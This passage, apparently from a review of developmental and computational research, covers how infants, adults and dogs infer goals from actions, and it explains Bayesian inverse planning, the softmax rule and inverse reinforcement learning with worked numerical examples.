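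The training results fit the motor theory less well than they first seem to. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, point out that trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys as they did in training, which is odd if they have learned what a goal is. Yet the infants also form expectations about reaching over barriers, although their training included no barriers, so they must have understood something about obstacles beforehand.

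It is also unclear how much motor skill the mittens teach. Van den Berg and Gredebäck's critical review, *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2021), reports mixed findings on whether trained infants reach any better once the mittens are off.

### Three-month-olds without training

Liu and colleagues suspected that the mittens help by making the action simpler to understand. Lifting a ball by hand depends on grip and weight, which an infant cannot see, whereas a sticky mitten only has to touch the ball. If they were right, an infant who has never worn mittens should do just as well when she sees a touch produce an obvious effect.

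The experiments included 152 untrained infants with an average age of 107 days. In most conditions, a woman reached over a barrier for a ball until the infant habituated. The barrier then disappeared, and she reached for the ball either directly or along the old curved path. In some conditions she picked the ball up, and in others it lit up and made a sound when she touched it.

| What infants saw | Infants | Mean looking time, curved reach | Mean looking time, direct reach |
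|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Ball lights up on touch | 20 | 15.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Ball lights up on touch, barrier never in the way | 20 | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Ball lights up after a short delay, without touch | 20 | 15.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Ball lights up on touch (repeat) | 26 | 12.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
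| Ball lights up after a short delay, without touch (repeat) | 26 | 11.4 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Together, a half-second delay and a two-centimetre gap between hand and ball were enough to eliminate the effect. Liu and colleagues preregistered the repeat and ran it without the experimenters knowing which version an infant was watching. The two groups differed clearly (p = 0.003), and small samples need this kind of direct comparison. The results for picking up the ball were weak and inconsistent.

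The experiments show that infants can make some sense of reaching before they can reach themselves, but not quite that three-month-olds expect efficiency. Liu and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with suggesting that infants might instead look longer at the old path because they notice that something has vanished from it. The contact effect would then show only that infants pay attention to obstacles when an action has a visible result. Three-month-olds have yet to pass Liu and Spelke's test with two curved paths.

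Untrained infants of this age had also failed Woodward's test with two toys. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) offers an explanation. When a hand always goes to the bear on the left, the person's goal may be the bear or the left-hand spot. Older infants assume that reaches are for objects, but three-month-olds may have no such assumption and find both goals equally likely. In the formal models, this is a difference in the goal prior, the probability an observer gives each possible goal before seeing the behaviour.

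Woo and colleagues first repeated the ambiguous version, with toys that changed colour when touched. Twenty infants looked at both test events for 22.0 seconds on average. The researchers then removed the ambiguity for new groups of 24. One group saw the actor reach for the same toy in two different places. These infants looked longer when he reached for another toy (13.2 seconds) than when he reached for the first toy in a new place (9.5 seconds). Another group saw him reach to the same place for different toys, and they looked longer when he reached to a new place (13.2 against 7.3 seconds). The result for places held in a further experiment in which he changed seats, so that his hand had to take a new path.

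Infants might have been tracking where colour changes happen, without any idea of a goal. To test this, Woo and colleagues had the actor look away and let his hand fall limply, back first, on the toy. The toy still changed colour, but the infants now looked about equally long at both events (11.4 and 11.6 seconds). This result differed significantly, though only just, from that of the matching experiment with real reaches (p = 0.034). The limp hand differed from a real reach in the actor's gaze, his control of the movement and the shape of his grasp, so the result does not show which of these the infants relied on.

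If Woo and colleagues are right, infants already understand that reaching has some goal, and mittens training teaches them that the goal is usually an object.

### Pooling the youngest infants

Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the original data from eight papers on infants aged two to four months, covering 650 infants in 30 conditions. After excluding 31 infants with an outsized influence on the results, they estimated how much each feature of an experiment contributed to the looking preferences of the remaining 619.

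In the experiments on goals, clear evidence of the person's goal mattered most. In one version of the model, the coefficient for this evidence was 3.4 (90% interval 0.6 to 6.5), with a 98% probability of being above zero. The coefficient for mittens training was 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.1), with an 83% probability of being above zero. Both effects were uncertain in a model that allowed more fully for similarities between experiments from the same paper, though that model fitted the data less well.

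The analysis does not rule out that training helps, and it is not independent of the experiments already described. Only three conditions, with 60 infants in all, gave clear evidence of the goal, and two of them were Woo and colleagues' experiments with the same toy and the same place. All the efficiency data come from the papers by Skerry and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, both co-authored by Spelke. Replications by other laboratories would add more than another reanalysis.

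### Seeing and doing in older infants

Later in infancy, what babies can do does seem to affect how they understand other people's actions. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff describe an experiment with ten-month-olds who could pull a cloth to get a toy sitting on it. Those who did this in a planned way, pulling quickly with their eyes on the toy, also understood that another person pulling a cloth was after the toy. Such correlations don't show that the skill causes the understanding, because a more advanced infant may be better at both.

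Recordings of brain activity have not settled the matter. A rhythm over the motor areas weakens both when infants act and when they watch others act, which researchers often take as a sign that the motor system is involved in perception. But the rhythm also weakens in eight-month-olds watching people walk, months before they can walk themselves. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff conclude that infants do not need experience of a specific action to understand it, but that experience has some effect. They leave open whether experience works through motor programmes or through what infants learn about goals while acting.

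They also proposed testing the motor account by temporarily preventing infants from making a movement. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, ran such a test with 48 infants. An experimenter moved her hand towards a large and a small object, with her fingers either wide apart or pinched together, and the researchers measured whether infants looked at the object that fitted her grip. For half of the trials, they taped each infant's thumb to the fingers beside it and put a mitten on top.

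Taping had no overall effect (p = 0.622), but its effect varied with the infants' fine motor skills, as rated by their parents. For each additional standard deviation of skill, taping reduced the preference for the matching object by about four percentage points more (p = 0.017). Infants with good finger control may therefore use it when they interpret somebody else's grip. But infants showed no overall preference for the matching object even with their hands free, and the researchers had not chosen the sample size to detect this interaction. The experiment also tested only whether infants can tell which object suits a grip, and an infant who can't could still see that the hand is reaching for something.

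### Learned early or innate

Three-month-olds who cannot yet reach for objects have watched other people do so every day. Liu and colleagues accept that these infants may have learned from this that people change objects by touching them. Alternatively, this expectation may develop before birth and guide what infants learn from the first people they see. The evidence for this is indirect. Newborns prefer to look at collisions in which one object seems to set another moving, and chicks reared under controlled conditions tend to imprint on objects that took part in such events. Liu and colleagues note that no study has shown that newborns of any species attribute causal powers to an agent.

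Most of the conclusions about older infants hold whether the expectation of efficiency is innate or learned. Six-month-olds still expect a box to move efficiently, and twelve-month-olds still infer a goal they cannot see. If infants learned the principle of efficient action, they learned it in an abstract form, since they apply it even to movements that no human body can make. The finding that infants can interpret reaches before they can reach also does not depend on what they knew at birth.

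If infants learned the principle by watching people, they presumably applied it to people first and extended it to balls and boxes later. Biro and colleagues' account, in which infants learn only later what agents usually look like, would then need changing. Luo (2011) found that three-month-olds attributed a goal to a self-propelled object that varied its route, which counts against people coming first. But the experiment had only 12 infants per condition, and Liu and Almeida removed 14 of the 36 infants from their analysis as too influential.

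If infants learn the expectation, it would also be less safe to assume that all of them have it. Kunin and colleagues believe that their studies mostly tested White infants in North America and Western Europe. A learned expectation could vary with what infants see, although people everywhere reach for things in front of their babies.

### Other species

Other primates also seem to see actions as directed at goals. Great apes look ahead to the object a person has reached for before, and marmosets treat humans, other marmosets and a monkey-like robot, but not inanimate objects, as having goals.

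*Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) adapted Woodward's test for 80 pet dogs. Each dog first watched one of four actors: a person walking about, a small robot that came when called, a robot that started and stopped by itself, or a robot whose starts and stops were hidden behind screens. The actor then approached one of two household objects, such as a watering can and a lamp, about ten times, always going to the same one. After the experimenters swapped the objects' positions, the dogs looked more at the actor's usual object before the actor turned towards either. They also looked at that object for longer when the actor went to the other one.

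These results were the same for all four actors. Gedai and colleagues had expected different results for the robot whose starts were hidden, but in the later trials it visibly set off by itself, so the experiment had no clearly inanimate actor for comparison. Many dogs did not look at either object in the relevant periods. Earlier studies of dogs disagree. One found that dogs attribute goals to a person but not to a box, and another found that they attribute goals to neither.

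Gedai and colleagues did not test efficiency. Their dogs may have learned only which object went with which actor, a concern Csibra also raised about infants in the two-toy test. The study also has little bearing on the motor account, because dogs approach objects all the time.

Csibra and Gergely have claimed that only humans search for a goal when no familiar one is in view. The dogs may have gone slightly beyond what this claim allows, since a watering can is hardly a familiar goal for a dog. But the can was visible and the actor had stopped beside it ten times, whereas the infants who watched one ball follow another off the screen had to infer an ending they had never seen. A version of that chase would be a fairer test for dogs.

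## The formal model: running a planner backwards

Under the principle of efficient action as Gergely and Csibra state it, a goal either explains an action or does not. But people hesitate and take wrong turnings, and much of what they do would serve several goals about equally well. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006) argued that an observer faces too much uncertainty to deduce a goal and has to weigh how probable each candidate is.

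They called their method inverse planning. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a situation and returns actions. An observer knows the actions and the situation but not the goal, so for each possible goal she estimates how likely a planner with that goal would be to act this way. The name comes from a comparison with vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene.

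### The planner

The planner solves a Markov decision problem, a mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts step by step. The description specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the transitions (how probable each next state is after a given action) and the cost of each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

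*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The transitions reflect that difficult shots often go astray, and every shot costs 1.

A plan specifies what to do in every state the agent might reach, and its expected cost is the average total the agent will pay before it reaches the goal. The expected cost of an action has two parts, what the agent pays now and what it can expect to pay afterwards:

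expected cost of an action = cost of the action + sum over next states of [P(next state | state, action) × expected cost from the next state]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a golfer can either hit over a pond or play a safe shot. If she hits over the pond, she has a 60% chance of needing one more stroke and a 40% chance of needing four, so her expected total is 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 strokes. The safe shot always leaves two more strokes, for a total of 3, so it is the better choice.

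In Baker and colleagues' mazes, the state is the agent's square on a grid and the positions of the walls and goals. The agent can stay where it is or move to any free square among the eight around it. A move along a row or column costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. Staying put also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep going, and there is no further cost once it reaches its goal. Every move succeeds, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest path to the goal.

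### Planners that make mistakes

A planner that always took the cheapest action would be too strict, because a single wasted step would rule out every goal for which that step was not the best. Baker and colleagues therefore use the softmax rule, which makes cheaper actions more probable without making dearer ones impossible:

P(action | goal, situation) = exp(−beta × expected cost of the action) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

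The determinism parameter, beta, sets how strictly the agent follows its best plan. When beta is zero, the agent acts at random. If one of two actions costs one unit less than the other, the agent chooses it 56% of the time when beta is 0.25, 73% when beta is 1 and 98% when beta is 4. These values span the range that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tested in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. The effect of beta depends on the unit of cost. If a researcher doubles every cost and halves beta, the agent behaves exactly as before, so one cannot compare values of beta between studies that measure cost differently.

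The rule gives an answer to the Premacks' question about the ball that jumps higher than it needs to. The extra height makes the jump less probable if the ball is heading to the other side, but doesn't rule out that goal. When beta is very large, the rule becomes the strict principle of efficient action. The drawback of the softer version is that no behaviour completely excludes a goal.

An agent may deviate from the most efficient path because it plans badly, because it slips, or because it has a reason that the observer doesn't know about, and beta does not distinguish between these causes.

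### From actions to goals

Bayes' rule turns the planner round:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The first term on the right comes from the planner, and the second is the observer's goal prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

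This example uses made-up costs and is based on the mazes in the 2009 paper. An agent stands on one side of a wall with a gap in it, and two possible goals, A and B, are on the other side.

| | Cost through the gap | Cost around the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 9 | 8 |
| Goal B | 6 | 10 |

The agent goes around the wall. With beta at 1, an agent heading for A would do this with probability 0.73, and one heading for B with probability 0.018. If the observer considered both goals equally likely beforehand, she should now give A a probability of 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.018), or about 0.98. The same detour is weaker evidence if the agent is more erratic. With beta at 0.25, the two probabilities are 0.56 and 0.27, so the observer should give A only about 0.68.

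Now suppose the wall has no gap. An agent has to go around it whichever goal it has, so both probabilities are 1 and A stays at 0.5. The same movements were informative before because the agent could have gone through the gap and didn't.

The softmax rule compares the lengths of different routes to the same goal, not the lengths of routes to different goals. The path around the wall is shorter for A (8) than for B (10), but that alone does not make A the more likely goal. Inferring the goal from that difference would favour A even when the wall is solid.

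Going around is also stronger evidence for A than using the gap would be for B. If the agent had gone through the gap, the probability of B would have been only about 0.79. An agent heading for A loses just 1 unit by using the gap and would do so 27% of the time, whereas an agent heading for B loses 4 units by going around.

The example treats the whole route as one choice. In the maze models, the agent makes a new choice at every step, and the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Taking logarithms turns the comparison between two goals into a running sum, as Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. A step that is equally probable under both goals adds nothing to the sum. Five steps that are each twice as probable under A as under B multiply the odds of A over B by 32.

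### Predicting the next action

An observer who is unsure of the goal can still predict what the agent will do. She works out the prediction for each goal and averages them, giving more weight to the goals she now finds more probable:

P(next action | actions, situation) = sum over goals of [P(next action | goal, situation) × P(goal | actions, situation)]

Suppose the agent in the example returns to its starting point and sets off again for the same goal. Before seeing anything, the observer should give the route around the wall a probability of 0.37. After seeing the agent take it once, she should raise that to 0.71 (with beta at 1). She is nearly certain about the goal but much less certain about the route, because the two routes to A are almost equally efficient.

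The formula still works when the situation changes, as long as the goal stays the same, because the planner can compute costs for the new layout. An observer who had only memorized the agent's move on each square could not adapt to the change. The example of the dot and the wall shows the same difference between a fixed routine and a goal.

In their 2006 paper, Baker and colleagues used the model to simulate the jumping-circle experiment. When the agent had detoured around an obstacle, the model gave the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one once the obstacle was gone. When the agent had made the same detour with nothing in its way, the difference was small, as it was for the infants in the control group.

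Gergely and Csibra concluded from the second result that the control infants had attributed no goal. The model explains the result differently. Its set of goals includes complex ones, such as reaching the object by way of a particular point, and pointless detours make these more probable. Equal looking times fit both explanations. Starting the circle from a new position might distinguish them, because only an infant who had inferred the extra point would expect the circle to pass through it.

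Infants can also infer an obstacle they cannot see, and the same machinery covers this if the observer treats the situation as the unknown:

P(situation | actions, goal) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(situation | goal)

In another example with invented figures, a jump has a cost of 8, the straight path has a cost of 5, and beta is 1. The agent would jump about 5% of the time if the path were clear, but must jump if an obstacle blocks it. An observer who gave an obstacle a 50% chance before seeing the jump should be about 95% sure of one afterwards.

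### Adding beliefs and perception

None of these formulas includes the agent's beliefs. The planner works from the actual situation, as does an observer who takes the teleological stance. Baker and colleagues describe this as a limiting case of a fuller model. If an agent can see everything, its beliefs match the facts, so the observer can leave the beliefs out.

Beliefs matter when an agent cannot see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student looking for lunch on a campus where up to two food trucks can park. He sees a Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, then turns back and eats at the Korean one.

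A planner who knew where both trucks were would never make this trip, so the simpler model can explain it only as noise, but a model that includes beliefs can account for it. Walking past the Korean truck was worth the effort only if the student thought he might find something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't looking for that one. He most likely wanted the Mexican truck, which sometimes comes to campus but was absent this time, and thought it might be there.

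To infer this, the observer needs a planner that can act on incomplete information. The task it solves is a partially observable Markov decision problem, in which the agent has beliefs about the state instead of direct knowledge of it. For a single action, the formula is:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | percepts, initial beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation)

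The first term is the softmax rule again. Desires are numbers that give the value of eating at each truck, and every step the agent takes subtracts a small fixed amount. The second term describes how the agent revises its beliefs after what it has seen, where beliefs are probabilities for each possible arrangement of trucks. The next describes perception, and the agent sees whatever is in its direct line of sight. The last term is the observer's prior. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented an earlier version of the model.

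Many people would say the student went round the building to see which truck was there. The model explains his looking by his wish for lunch and his uncertainty about the trucks, without giving him a separate goal of seeing which truck is there. If the building had a window closer to him than the corner, the model would in some cases predict that he would look through it first. "He went to look" and "he hoped for Mexican food" describe his behaviour at different levels, and here they lead to the same expectations.

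Beliefs make the observer's task much harder. Jara-Ettinger (2019) points out in a review of this approach, *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, that such models can evaluate only complete descriptions of what an agent believes, whereas people infer specific beliefs. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out leftover wine, we conclude that she did not know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people start by assuming that others believe roughly what they do, and then look only for the differences that matter.

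### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists had already worked on a version of this problem. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of working out the reward from the behaviour. They suggested that a machine could use this method to learn a skill from an expert, or that a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimizing.

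Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, every outcome is worth the same, so all behaviour is optimal. They dealt with this by preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the ambiguity remains even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment.

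Inverse planning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning but differs in two ways. Ng and Russell looked for a single reward function and assumed that the behaviour was optimal, while the psychological models allow for mistakes and assign probabilities to many possible goals. The psychological models also restrict what can count as a goal. A reward function can attach any number to any state of the world, but people mostly think of goals as reaching an object, perhaps by way of something else. This restriction excludes most of the reward functions that would fit the behaviour equally well.

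Inverse planning recovers a reward function, but the mathematics does not determine what to call it. Jara-Ettinger observes that researchers have variously interpreted the function as a goal, a desire and an intention tied to one context. These interpretations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do later. A good fit to someone's behaviour in a maze is therefore no evidence that the inferred "goal" will last.

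### What the observer has to bring

The formula returns a precise probability, but that probability depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. In the gap example, A has a probability of 0.98 under her original assumptions. The following table shows how this changes when she changes one assumption at a time.

| Original assumption | Changed assumption | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Only distance is costly | Squeezing through the gap costs an extra 5 | 0.58 |
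| A and B are the only possible goals | There is a third, C, which costs 5 around the wall and 12 through the gap | 0.42 |
| A and B are equally likely beforehand | B is nine times as likely as A | 0.82 |
| Beta is 1 | Beta is 0.25 | 0.68 |

The observer first needs a cost function. She can make a good guess for a person walking, because walking takes the same sort of effort for her. It is much harder to tell what takes effort for a chatbot, and if she relies on her own sense of effort, she may mistake something that came easily to it for a sign of determination.

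The observer also needs a set of possible goals, with a prior over them. If the agent's real goal is missing from the set, the formula divides all the probability among the wrong ones, and may give one of them a high probability. A larger set can make it too easy to find a goal that fits, because any path, however erratic, is perfectly efficient for an agent that wanted to pass through each of its points in turn. The model limits this by giving complex goals a lower prior, so an additional subgoal has to explain enough of the behaviour to outweigh the reduction.

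Baker and colleagues illustrate the choice with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and gone on to the next one. They built a version of the model for each explanation. The first has a single fixed goal, so it can explain the turn only through a low beta. The second gives the agent a small chance of switching goals after each step, and the third allows a subgoal on the way. The three versions give different predictions about what she is likely to do next, even though they are based on the same behaviour.

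The noise model, here the softmax rule with its parameter beta, determines how strongly a deviation from an efficient path counts against a goal. A high beta makes direct paths very probable and erratic ones very improbable, while a low beta spreads probability more evenly across paths. An observer who sets beta too high will treat accidental deviations as deliberate and infer elaborate goals to explain them.

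The last assumption is that the moving thing is an agent. It has no row in the table because the formula only compares goals with one another and doesn't test this assumption. If a ball rolled around the wall along a groove in the floor, the formula would still give a probability of 0.98 that it was heading for A. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by telling participants that they were watching intelligent aliens. For other cases, they sketch a model with an additional level, where the observer first considers whether the movement comes from an intentional agent, an animate being without intentions or an inanimate object.

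### Judgements and mechanisms

People's judgements could match the formula without their brains evaluating it, and Baker and colleagues explicitly claim only the match in their 2017 paper. They refer to the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the machinery that carries out the procedure. Their model describes the problem. An observer of the hungry student might, for example, first work out what he likes by assuming he had no particular expectations, then use the answer to work out what he had expected. This way, she would not have to consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once.

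They have good reason to be cautious, because finding the best plan under incomplete information is intractable in general, and their own programs used approximations. Other researchers have applied the same formula with different procedures. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) estimates costs with a standard search algorithm for finding short paths. Zhang and colleagues use a language model instead of a hand-written planner to estimate how probable each action is, given a goal and a belief. Their system answered 81.3% of questions correctly on a test about people searching for things in a flat, while human participants scored 93.0%. All three programs can be doing inverse planning in Marr's first sense, even though they work so differently.

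A much cruder rule, that an agent wants whatever it last moved towards, can also give the right answer much of the time. It agrees with the full model whenever the agent takes a direct path to one object. Only behaviour on which the rule and the model disagree, such as a detour around a wall with a gap in it, can show that people do more than follow the agent's heading.

If people do run a planner backwards, they could be using a theory of how agents choose, or they could be using the machinery with which they plan their own actions and asking what would have made them act as the other agent did. The equations are the same in both cases. In 2009, Baker and colleagues proposed measuring how observers themselves plan in a task, then testing whether this predicts how they interpret others in the same task.

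Agents may or may not be the approximate cost-minimizers that observers assume them to be. They may well be when moving around to find food, and then an observer who assumes it will usually be right. In other areas, such as choices between gambles, people depart from the rational standard in well-documented ways, but observers may still assume rationality. Baker and colleagues suggest that this assumption is why demonstrations of human irrationality are so compelling.

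## Adult judgements compared with the model

An inverse planner gives each possible goal a probability. People can rate the same goals after watching the same movement, so researchers can compare each rating with the model's probability for that goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker and colleagues reported three such experiments, with dots moving through simple mazes. They compared four versions of the model to test whether it could account for people's ratings and to learn what kinds of goal people consider.

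| Version | What it assumes | How it explains a sudden turn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | The agent has one goal until it gets there | A mistake | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | After each move, the agent may choose its goal again | A change of mind | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | The agent has a final goal and perhaps a stop on the way | An errand | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
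| Latest-move heuristic | The agent wants whatever it last moved towards | A new target | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures are correlations between each version's predictions and people's average answers. Baker and colleagues cross-validated them, so a version with more parameters doesn't get a higher correlation by fitting noise. They had to extend the changing-goals version and the heuristic before either could predict the routes in Experiment 3.

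The heuristic is an extreme case of the changing-goals version, in which the agent chooses its goal afresh after every move, so its earlier moves give no evidence about its current goal.

### Going round a wall with a gap in it

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's participant pool watched a dot cross a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Two possible goals, A and B, were in the right-hand corners, and a third, C, was in one of four other places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap in the middle. Each of the 99 animations paused partway with the dot's trail still on the screen. Participants then picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale.

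The changing-goals version matched adults' ratings best, but the heuristic came within 0.01 of it. Although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), we can learn little from it because the heuristic and the planners make similar predictions for most paths.

People's judgements differed from the heuristic's at the tenth and eleventh steps of the trials with a gap in the wall. Once the dot has gone round the wall, its tenth step fits A and B equally well, so the heuristic rates them about equal. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They had evidently taken into account that an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap instead of round the wall. All three versions of the planning model also favoured A.

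In some animations the eleventh step was ambiguous too, and people still favoured A. In others the dot turned towards B, and people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal version still favoured A after the turn because it uses the dot's whole path, and the subgoal version shifted only weakly towards B. These trials account for all of the heuristic's large errors and most of the large errors made by the fixed-goal and subgoal versions.

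When the dot went around a solid wall, people considered A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they already rated B less likely by the seventh step. The only difference was that the dot could have gone through the gap and didn't. The infants in the jumping-circle experiment were also sensitive to whether another route was available when they distinguished a necessary jump from a pointless one.

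In the best-fitting version of the model, the dot had a 25% chance of choosing a goal afresh after each move. Baker and colleagues describe this as low, and take it to mean that people expect goals to persist. But it means a fresh choice every four moves on average, on paths of up to 16 moves. The parameter may also partly reflect something else, such as people forgetting or discounting the dot's earlier moves, which would also give its recent moves more weight. Either way, the model's excellent fit is not evidence that participants saw the dots as having lasting goals.

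A simple rule might do better if it took account of walls. *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) tested such a rule with a red dot and a green dot, each of which might be approaching or avoiding the other. The rule checks whether a dot has moved closer to the other along the shortest open route. Twenty people judged 56 animations, some of which showed exactly the same movements and differed only in the gaps in the wall.

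Unlike the rule, people took the position of the gaps into account. When the red dot moved towards the green one and had an exit behind it, they were confident that it was trying to approach, presumably because a dot that wanted to escape would have left. Without that exit, they were unsure. The red dot might then have had to move towards the green one to get past it. A planning model predicted both judgements.

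Baker and colleagues also compared a model in which a dot plans by anticipating the other dot's moves with one in which it expects the other dot to move at random. The two models made similar predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether people think such dots have thoughts about each other.

### Asking what it had in mind earlier

In Experiment 2, sixteen people first saw the whole path of a dot, which the instructions had introduced as an alien. A cross then marked an earlier point on the path, and they rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. The 95 animations came from the same set of paths as before.

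The fixed-goal and subgoal versions did badly, at 0.57 and 0.58, because each assigns one overall goal to the complete path and so gives the same answer for every point along it. People's answers varied along the path and ended with the goal that the last moves suggested.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that people think of goals as changeable, because the question invited that answer. It would be odd to ask what someone had in mind at a particular moment if it had been the same throughout. Baker and colleagues accept that the task may have encouraged people to infer changes. They had also told participants, in a slightly different introduction, that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may be why a lower beta fitted best this time. Although the paths were the same, the chance of choosing a new goal rose from 25% to 65% per move, or a new choice about every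 one and a half moves.

### When a detour counts as an errand

An observer who allows for subgoals risks inferring one from every small deviation in a path. Baker and colleagues give the example of somebody walking home from work. A single small deviation probably doesn't reflect a subgoal. If she makes the same deviation every day, she may be buying groceries, and if she passes the shop even when she sets out from the doctor's, she almost certainly is.

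Experiment 3 showed 23 people an alien travelling to an orange triangle four times, from different starting points. After each trip, participants predicted its route from a new starting point, choosing between a direct route and one that passed through a particular square. Each set of trips used a new alien in a different colour, so that participants would not carry over what they had learned from the previous one.

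| What the four trips looked like | Did people expect the alien to stop on the way? |
|---|---|
| It bent round a wall, always through the same square | No |
| It made detours that the wall did not require, always through the same square | Yes, most strongly |
| It took fairly direct paths with no wall, and no square was common to all of them | No, least of all |
| It made detours with no wall in the way, always through the same square | Yes |

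When people inferred a stop, they grew more confident with each trip. They were also more confident when the square was further from the triangle, which made the detour longer.

The subgoal version predicted this pattern closely, including how fast people's confidence grew. To see why, suppose there is a 60% chance that an agent intends to make a stop, which is equally likely to be at any of the grid's 136 squares. A stop at a particular square then starts with a probability of about 0.4%, compared with 40% for no stop. Suppose also that each detour through that square is eight times as likely (an invented figure) if the agent means to stop there. If we compare only these two explanations, the simpler one stays more probable until the third trip: the probability of the stop is 8% after one trip, 41% after two, 85% after three and 98% after four.

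Both rival models failed because neither can represent the fact that the alien keeps going to the same place. The fixed-goal version always predicts the direct route, whatever the alien has done before. The changing-goals version treats each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts further changes in no particular direction.

Heider's test for whether a moving particle is rightly described as going "towards that object" is to change its starting point, and Baker and colleagues themselves make the connection to his notion of equifinality. Their participants used changes in the starting point to choose between levels of description. They ascribed only the broader goal of reaching the triangle while the wall or chance could explain the bends in the path, and added a more detailed goal when the bends recurred where nothing else explained them.

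People seemed to think in terms of changing goals in the first two experiments but subgoals in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because people also infer which kind of goal suits the agents they are watching. They found that in each experiment, the version of the model that made the full set of animations most probable also matched people's answers best.

The agreement covers only three cases, and only the top-ranked version in each. In Experiment 1, the heuristic explained the animations worst of the four versions but matched people's ratings almost as well as the top-ranked version did. A more convincing test would be to show people two different sets of paths and then ask them the same question about a new path.

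### When the movement is the goal

Every goal in these mazes is a place. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, asked what people do when no place or object explains a movement. They showed 128 American adults a cartoon character called Tim who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. Twenty-six of them saw him surrounded by balls and boxes, apparently sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space.

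Everyone agreed Tim was moving intentionally. All 26 who saw the balls said he meant to sort them. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 said he simply meant to make those movements, for instance to jump and then slide. Another 33 suggested an external goal, often one they could not see, such as catching or reaching something above his head. A few said he was dancing or exercising.

Schachner and Carey then showed Tim's next move and asked whether people had expected it. Among those who saw the empty space and thought the movements were the goal, 36 of 43 expected him to keep alternating between left and right. Among those who thought he had some other goal, only 15 of 26 did, no better than chance. These two groups had watched the same film, but their expectations differed depending on the goal they ascribed to Tim. With the balls present, only 2 of 26 people expected the pattern to continue,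 because the last ball belonged on the other side.

A later experiment tested whether people described the movements only because they had no answer and felt obliged to write something. Participants were also asked what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody answered with his movements, and 42 of 60 said that they didn't know or that he had no secret.

A third experiment, with 154 people, tested when viewers say that the movement itself is the goal. Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. When he only hopped towards the box, none of the 30 viewers said that hopping was his goal, and 28 gave a goal such as putting the star in the box. When he hopped there and back, 10 of 30 said that he just meant to hop. The number rose to 12 of 30 when he added a third leg, towards the box again, and to 13 of 30 when he added a fourth.

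The differences after the second leg are not significant, so repetition alone does not explain the answers. Tim's failure to get anywhere does not explain them either, since he ended up in the same place after three legs as after one. But at the second leg, his path stopped being an efficient way to reach the box.

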